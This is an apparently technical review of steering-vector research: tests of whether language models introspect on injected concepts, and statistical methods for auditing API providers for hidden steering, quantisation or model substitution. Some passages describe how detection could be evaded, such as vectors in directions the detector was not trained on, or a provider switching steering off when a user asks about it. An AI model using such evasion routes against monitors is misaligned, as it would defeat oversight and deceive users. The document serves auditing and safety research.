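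To apply this test to steered text, an experimenter gives the outsider the prompt and everything the model wrote before its report, but not the report itself. An outsider who also saw the report would have all the information the model had revealed, so the model could never guess better than the outsider. The experimenter then compares the outsider's guess about the vector with the model's.

A model's report can add information about its state and still be less reliable than an outsider's guess. Suppose an outsider can identify which of two concepts was injected 90% of the time from the style of the text, and the model's report is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. The report adds 0.07 bits to what the outsider knows, but because the outsider is more accurate, the model has not shown introspection by the standard of Song and colleagues.

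An outsider can only guess the answer to Lindsey's question, because the prompt is the same in every trial and the model has written nothing since the injection began. Singh and colleagues agree that this design requires privileged access, meaning that the input alone isn't enough to solve the task, but they argue that privileged access isn't sufficient for introspection. Any computation in a language model uses its activations, including deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vectors are too long would also beat the outsider.

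Other apparent evidence of introspection fails even this test. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed a model example sentences labelled according to its own activations, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with a simple classifier trained on the input's word vectors as they were before the model processed them in context, so the task didn't require access to the model's later activations.

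Training can greatly increase how much a model reveals about steering. *Steering Awareness* presents trained detection as a verifiable form of privileged access. The best model detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives. If half the trials contained an injection, its answers would give about 0.87 bits of information about whether one was present, eight times as much as Claude's. Singh and colleagues object that such training may create a mechanism for this one task, so the result doesn't show that the original model could introspect.

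The apparent difference between a model's access to itself and its beliefs about other models can depend on the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in their earlier interpretation that they had found direct access. They had based it on a steered Qwen, which at some layers reported injections in itself far more often than in another model. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they used an equally long prompt about Qwen itself, Qwen also reported few injections at those layers. A shorter prompt about another model raised the rate of reported injections considerably, though often not to the rate for Qwen itself.

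### When the text gives little information

If a steered model writes a long text before answering, an outsider with the weights and the candidate vectors may be able to identify the vector from that text with certainty. The model's report then adds no information, even if the model introspects perfectly. A fair test of introspection therefore needs earlier text that reveals little about the vector, or no earlier text.

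A model may also deny an injection even though its activations contain a clear signal of it, in which case the text gives little information. In trials where their models coherently denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, then fell in the late layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. But a signal favouring "yes" in the activations is no better evidence of metacognition than a "yes" in the answer, because the same simple mechanisms could produce either.

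Some of this suppression may come from training models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. If steered and unsteered trials were equally likely, that would increase the presence information from 0.06 to 0.28 bits. They also trained a vector to encourage correct reports and left it on permanently. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without any false positives. They argue that the vector mainly made an existing ability easier to express, because it also helped when they injected the concept at a later layer.

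Concept injection also tests only one kind of self-knowledge. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injected vectors during training, so the experiment may misrepresent what they can do in more natural situations. A model that can't report an injected "bread" vector might still report how confident it is in an answer, and measuring how much information the text contains about the vector wouldn't test that ability.

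## Detecting tampering from the text

Most people use large language models through a company's server and see only the text it returns. The company could add a steering vector without telling them, perhaps to make the model favour certain products. An auditor who suspects this has to decide whether a text came from the declared model or from that model with a vector added. Text information describes how much a text reveals about steering on average, but the auditor also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, and that rule must produce few false alarms.

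### The likelihood-ratio test

Suppose the auditor has the model's weights and the suspected vector, and knows the prompt and the decoding settings. Let p₀ be the distribution of texts without steering and p₁ the distribution with the vector. The auditor computes the likelihood gap, here in nats,

Λ(y) = ln p₁(y|x) − ln p₀(y|x)

and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold t. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 states that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more steered texts. Adding a text to the list that triggers an alarm raises the false-alarm rate by p₀(y) and the detection rate by p₁(y), so the best list contains the texts with the highest ratio of p₁ to p₀.

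A threshold of t nats also limits false alarms. Every text that triggers an alarm is more than eᵗ times as likely with the vector as without it. The probabilities of these texts add up to at most 1 with the vector, so without it they add up to less than e⁻ᵗ. A threshold of 13.8 nats therefore keeps the false-alarm rate to at most about one in a million for text of any length. This holds even if the auditor checks the running score after every token and stops as soon as it crosses the threshold.

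How much text the auditor needs depends on how fast the score grows. If the model was steered, the expected score per token is the KL divergence D(p₁‖p₀) between the next-token distributions. If it wasn't, the expected score is −D(p₀‖p₁), so the total tends to fall. Stein's lemma gives the resulting error rate. If the auditor accepts missing some fixed share of steered texts, the lowest possible false-alarm rate after n tokens is roughly

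e^(−nD), with D = D(p₁‖p₀)

In its basic form, the lemma assumes that tokens are independent and all have the same divergence.

The system prompt behind Hu and colleagues' number lists changed the loss by 0.106 nats per token. If a steering vector produced the same average score, the total would reach 13.8 nats after about 130 tokens, or roughly 100 English words.

At 130 tokens, the average steered text just reaches the threshold, so the auditor would miss about half of steered texts. Catching 95% would take about 240 tokens if the scores are roughly normal with a variance twice their average, as is typical of small shifts. When most of the evidence comes from a few words, the scores vary more and the auditor needs a longer text.

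### Why real cases need more text

In a list of numbers or a piece of code, many tokens are almost certain with or without the vector, so they add almost nothing to the score. Weak vectors also leave much less evidence. Halving a weak vector's strength cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so the example would need about 520 tokens instead of 130.

If the auditor doesn't know the vector but has a list of K candidates, p₁ becomes the average of the text's probabilities under all of them. This average is at least 1/K of the probability under the true vector, so the score drops by at most ln K. For the 821 concepts in Lederman and Mahowald's list, the drop is at most 6.7 nats, which 63 more tokens would make up at 0.106 nats each. A long list therefore requires little extra text, but the auditor has to score the text under every vector on it.

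An unknown prompt is a bigger problem, because providers often add a system prompt that users can't see, so p₀ could be any of several distributions. To keep the false-alarm guarantee, the score has to exceed the threshold against every prompt that an honest provider might have used. The amount of text the auditor needs then depends on the honest prompt whose effect is closest to the vector's. If an honest prompt has exactly the same effect as the vector, the auditor can't tell them apart with any amount of text.

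Filtering can make the test fail completely. In the earlier three-word example, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 without steering, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 with vector 1. Unsteered words score −1.32 bits on average. If an honest provider removes every A, the average rises to +1.40 bits, because B and C are then equally common. An auditor who doesn't know about the filter will accuse the provider after about 14 words. The earlier correction for filtering works only if the auditor knows the filter.

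### Fitting a vector to the text

An auditor who has the weights but no candidate vectors can fit a vector to the text, as in the vector-recovery experiments. The fitted vector will make that text more likely even if nobody steered the model, because the fit picks up chance patterns in the words. Under a standard large-sample approximation, the average gain is half a nat per adjustable number. A vector of 4,000 numbers would therefore gain about 2,000 nats on unsteered text, far above any sensible threshold.

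The solution is to fit the vector on some of the texts and compute the score on the others. The fitted vector then doesn't depend on the scored texts, so the e⁻ᵗ limit on false alarms applies again, even if the fit is bad. A bad fit only makes the test miss more steered text.

Testing with a recovered vector instead of the original may lose a moderate share of the average score. The vectors that Morgulis and Hewitt recovered for animals in DeepSeek-7B had an average cosine of 0.75 with the originals. For weak vectors, a recovered vector with cosine c keeps about c² of the average score if the auditor chooses the best strength and the two vectors' effects on the logits are as similar as the vectors themselves. Here that is 56%, so the test would need about 1.8 times as much text. But each recovery used 10,000 lists, so this approach suits an auditor who has a large archive from one provider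 rather than a single suspicious answer.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

An auditor without access to probabilities can still compare samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from an online service. They counted the positions at which two answers have the same token, k, and calculated

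E[k(y,y′)] + E[k(z,z′)] − 2E[k(y,z)]

where y and y′ come from the trusted copy and z and z′ from the service. If both run the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and the result is zero on average.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models with known changes. Some were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save money, and others had a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that identifies the text later. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Each answer had up to 50 tokens, so the auditor needed at most 12,500 tokens from the service. They then tested 31 commercial services that ran Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 produced different output from the weights that Meta had published.

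Later work found the test less reliable for subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports detection rates below 20% for 8-bit quantisation of smaller models, usually close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce. It also reports that running the model with different software could produce a false result.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of answers needed from the service to one per prompt by using the trusted copy more. For each prompt, they generated 100 answers with the copy, then scored these and the service's answer by how high the copy ranked each token among its possible next tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any position when the 101 answers are ordered by score. The test checks whether this is true over 100 prompts.

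Both methods compare the service with one reference set-up, or at most two, but honest providers run the same model in many ways. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. It has four steps:

1. Run the claimed model over each answer. For each token, compute its surprisal (the negative log-probability) and subtract the average surprisal the model would expect at that position. Add up the differences and divide by their expected standard deviation.
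2. Find the temperature at which these scores average about zero over the whole batch.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a threshold that is high enough for 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, including different temperatures, a default system prompt and penalties for repeating words.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every service. They then simulated a provider that secretly answers 10% of requests with another model. The table shows the detection rates with 200 requests when the provider claims to run Qwen3.8-27B.

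| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party server | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's server | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The two older tests, adapted and recalibrated to allow for the same legitimate set-ups, detected none of the main substitutions in short answers. A test misses more when it allows for more legitimate explanations. API-TAIL still works because it looks for individual answers that don't fit the batch. But results from the developer's server show that detection rates can depend heavily on serving conditions. In long answers, Qwen3.6-27B was fairly easy to detect on one server but almost impossible on the other.

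None of these studies tested a steering vector, and API-TAIL's design may be poorly suited to detecting one. A provider who steers every answer shifts the whole batch, and adjusting the temperature could hide part of the shift. A strong vector that introduces improbable words would probably still push many answers above the limit.

### Choosing prompts that reveal small changes

An auditor who can query the service may learn more from one well-chosen word than from a long answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. They show that for small changes, the evidence in the next token depends on

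SNR² = Var(δ) / τ²

Here δ is the change in each token's logit, τ is the temperature, and the variance is weighted by the token probabilities. Half of this variance is the approximate KL divergence that Entesari and colleagues derived for weak vectors at temperature 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the variance vanishes if one token clearly has the highest logit. If tokens tie for the highest logit, the variance generally stays positive, and dividing by τ² makes the evidence grow without limit.

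Suppose "meeting" and "wedding" have equal logits and the temperature is 0.02. Raising the logit of "wedding" by 0.1 increases its probability from 50% to 99.3%. If its logit starts 2 below that of "meeting", the same increase leaves its probability practically zero. The formula was derived for changes to a model's weights, but it should also hold for weak steering vectors, because they affect the next token through the same logit shifts.

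The method sends each short random prompt three times at temperature 0 and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts for 78% of 131 commercial services, even though exact ties between the most likely next tokens should almost never occur. They attribute the differing answers to rounding and other small variations between runs. The auditor later repeats the prompts and checks whether the answers have changed.

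On nine open models altered by fine-tuning, pruning or random noise, a test using five such prompts with three samples each ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for Gao and colleagues' test at the same cost. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the method found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

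This approach can't help with a text that already exists, because the auditor has to choose the prompts. It also compares the service with its own past, so it won't reveal a vector that was on from the beginning.

If the provider cooperates, the auditor can run a stricter check by using the same random seed for the service and the trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this kind of check from tests that compare distributions. With the same seed, both should draw the same tokens apart from occasional rounding differences. The auditor could then detect a steering vector from changes in the tokens, even if the new tokens would be unremarkable in an ordinary sample.

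### Why a positive result doesn't identify steering

Any change that alters the text probabilities can trigger these tests. Zhu and colleagues tried their test on several kinds of change, varying the share of altered answers from 0 to 100%. The table gives the detection rate averaged over that range.

| Change | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt that disables safety rules | 86–90% |
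| 4-bit quantisation | 39–64% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 5–13% |

Their test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. It gave the same signal in every case, so an auditor can't tell from a high score whether the provider is manipulating users, saving memory or running a model it has trained further.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the earlier two-sample test to one company's service, it detected a difference every time. The service had removed the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the characters and disrupted the test's position-by-position comparison. After they restored the space, the test detected a difference only 21% of the time.

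API-TAIL can also flag providers for using legitimate settings. Without repetition penalties in its list of legitimate set-ups, it would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits with short answers. Even with them, it flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That result is a false alarm for someone who wants to know which model is running, but correct for someone who wants to know whether anything has been added to their prompt.

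Fitting a vector doesn't show whether steering caused the change either. A vector can imitate part of a system prompt's effect, as it did for the cat-loving teachers, so the model with the vector added may predict new answers better than the unaltered model even if the provider only changed the prompt.

### Making the mechanism the hidden variable

To find out whether text can identify steering as the cause, the experimenter makes the cause itself the hidden variable. Let M be the mechanism, which might be no change, a steering vector, a system prompt, fine-tuning, quantisation or a different temperature. Each mechanism has many versions θ, such as different vectors or different prompts. The experimenter draws M at random, then draws a version, and generates a text. The probability of a text under mechanism m is the average over its versions:

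p(y|x,m) = Σ p(θ|m) p(y|x,m,θ)

The same formula as before then gives the information about the mechanism, I(M;Y|x). The chain rule separates this from the information about which vector or which prompt was used. A text might perfectly reveal the concept "cats" and still give the reader no information about whether a vector or a prompt caused it.

The three-word example shows how much the alternative explanations matter. Suppose vector 1 is on, and the auditor wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of blaming it if another explanation is true. Raising the temperature to 3 increases the probabilities of B and C equally, while the prompt in the last row is invented to resemble the vector.

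| Explanation to rule out | A, B, C | Evidence per word (bits) | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.565 | 13 |
| Temperature 3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.643 | 31 |
| Similar prompt | 0.25, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.010 | about 1,900 |

As with the basic test, an auditor using texts of these lengths catches only about half of the steered ones. The auditor needs 13 words to show that something changed, but about 150 times as many to show that the prompt didn't cause the change.

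The choice of vectors and prompts can make the task artificially easy. If all the vectors stand for animals and all the prompts concern politeness, a reader can tell steering from prompting by the topic. A fairer experiment pairs each vector with prompts that have a similar effect. One way to find such a prompt is to search for the one that best predicts the steered text, as Hu and colleagues did with SALVE. The experimenter should also test the reader on vectors and prompts that weren't used to train it.

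The result applies only to the listed mechanisms. If the real mechanism is missing, the probabilities still add up to 100%, and a listed one may look convincing because the others fit worse. The auditor can partly guard against this by checking whether the text is typical of the most probable mechanism, using the kind of score in the first step of API-TAIL. A text that is very improbable under every listed mechanism should count as unexplained.

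### A model trained to report steering

The auditor may also be able to ask the model whether it is being steered. Models that haven't been trained to detect injections report only some of them, but training can make their reports much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models on examples with and without injected vectors for 500 concepts. They also included random vectors and trained the models to deny an injection in those cases, then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

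They justify the training with a likelihood-ratio test on activations instead of text. Suppose that, without steering, the activation H varies around an average μ with covariance Σ and follows a normal distribution. Adding αv moves the average but leaves the spread unchanged. The best test then depends on the sum vᵀΣ⁻¹(H − μ), which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The two cases are separated by

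SNR = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

standard deviations. The KL divergence between them is SNR²/2 nats, so the formula can be compared with the scores for text. Detection should rise steeply with strength. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an SNR of 2 gives a detection rate of 37%, and an SNR of 4 gives 95%.

In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2, a steeper rise than the formula predicts. The formula's curve through the last two points would give 29% at strength 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 11%, much higher than the study found. The formula explains why strength and direction matter, but it doesn't describe the trained model exactly.

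The table shows results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported an injection in its 125 control trials, but 125 trials are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 2.4%. Separate tests of Gemma with injections at different token positions found false-positive rates of 4% to 6%. If one conversation in 1,000 is steered and the false-positive rate is 2.4%, about 4% of Qwen's alarms would be correct. The likelihood-ratio test can be set to one false alarm in a million because its limit on false alarms is calculated from the probabilities without relying on control trials.

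The trained models also detect only certain vectors. For Gemma, detection was at least 64% when a vector's cosine similarity to the kind used in training was above 0.6, even if it came from a different method. Detection was 9% or less for vectors adjusted to the same length but built with three methods that produced other directions. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could use one of these vectors. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through the network, it reported an injection in every control trial.

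Training had serious side effects. Gemma's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the trained changes down to 90% kept detection high but raised the maths score to only 33.2%. Training also didn't make the models resistant to steering. Steering towards wrong answers succeeded in 39.6% of trials with the trained Gemma, up from 14.1% before training. Even without steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%.

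### Adding the model's answer to the text test

An auditor can add the model's answer to the other evidence. If Qwen answers "yes" in 95.5% of trials with an injection and 2.4% of controls, a "yes" adds ln(0.955/0.024) = 3.7 nats to the score. That is as much evidence as about 35 tokens of ordinary text provide at 0.106 nats per token. A "no" subtracts 3.1 nats. Either answer counts for less if it partly repeats evidence from the earlier text.

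The answer is most useful when the model has written little or when the steering vector has barely changed what it wrote. It also helps an auditor who can't compute the probabilities, because reading a "yes" requires no access to the weights. An auditor who can compute the probabilities for the trained model gains nothing from treating the answer separately, because the likelihood gap already includes its tokens.

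The model's answer about injected thoughts helps only if the provider runs the trained model and doesn't alter its replies. A dishonest provider could switch the steering vector off whenever a user asks about them. The likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem because it uses ordinary text instead of a special question.

A trained model might also help distinguish a vector from a prompt, since it has access to activations that the reader of the text can't see. *Steering Awareness* tested Gemma with misleading prompts. Gemma identified the injected concept 89% of the time when the prompt named a different concept, and 70% of the time when the system prompt set up the wrong topic. But both tests included an injection, so showing that the model can separate the two causes would also require control trials with an "obsessed" prompt and no injection, like those of Singh and colleagues.
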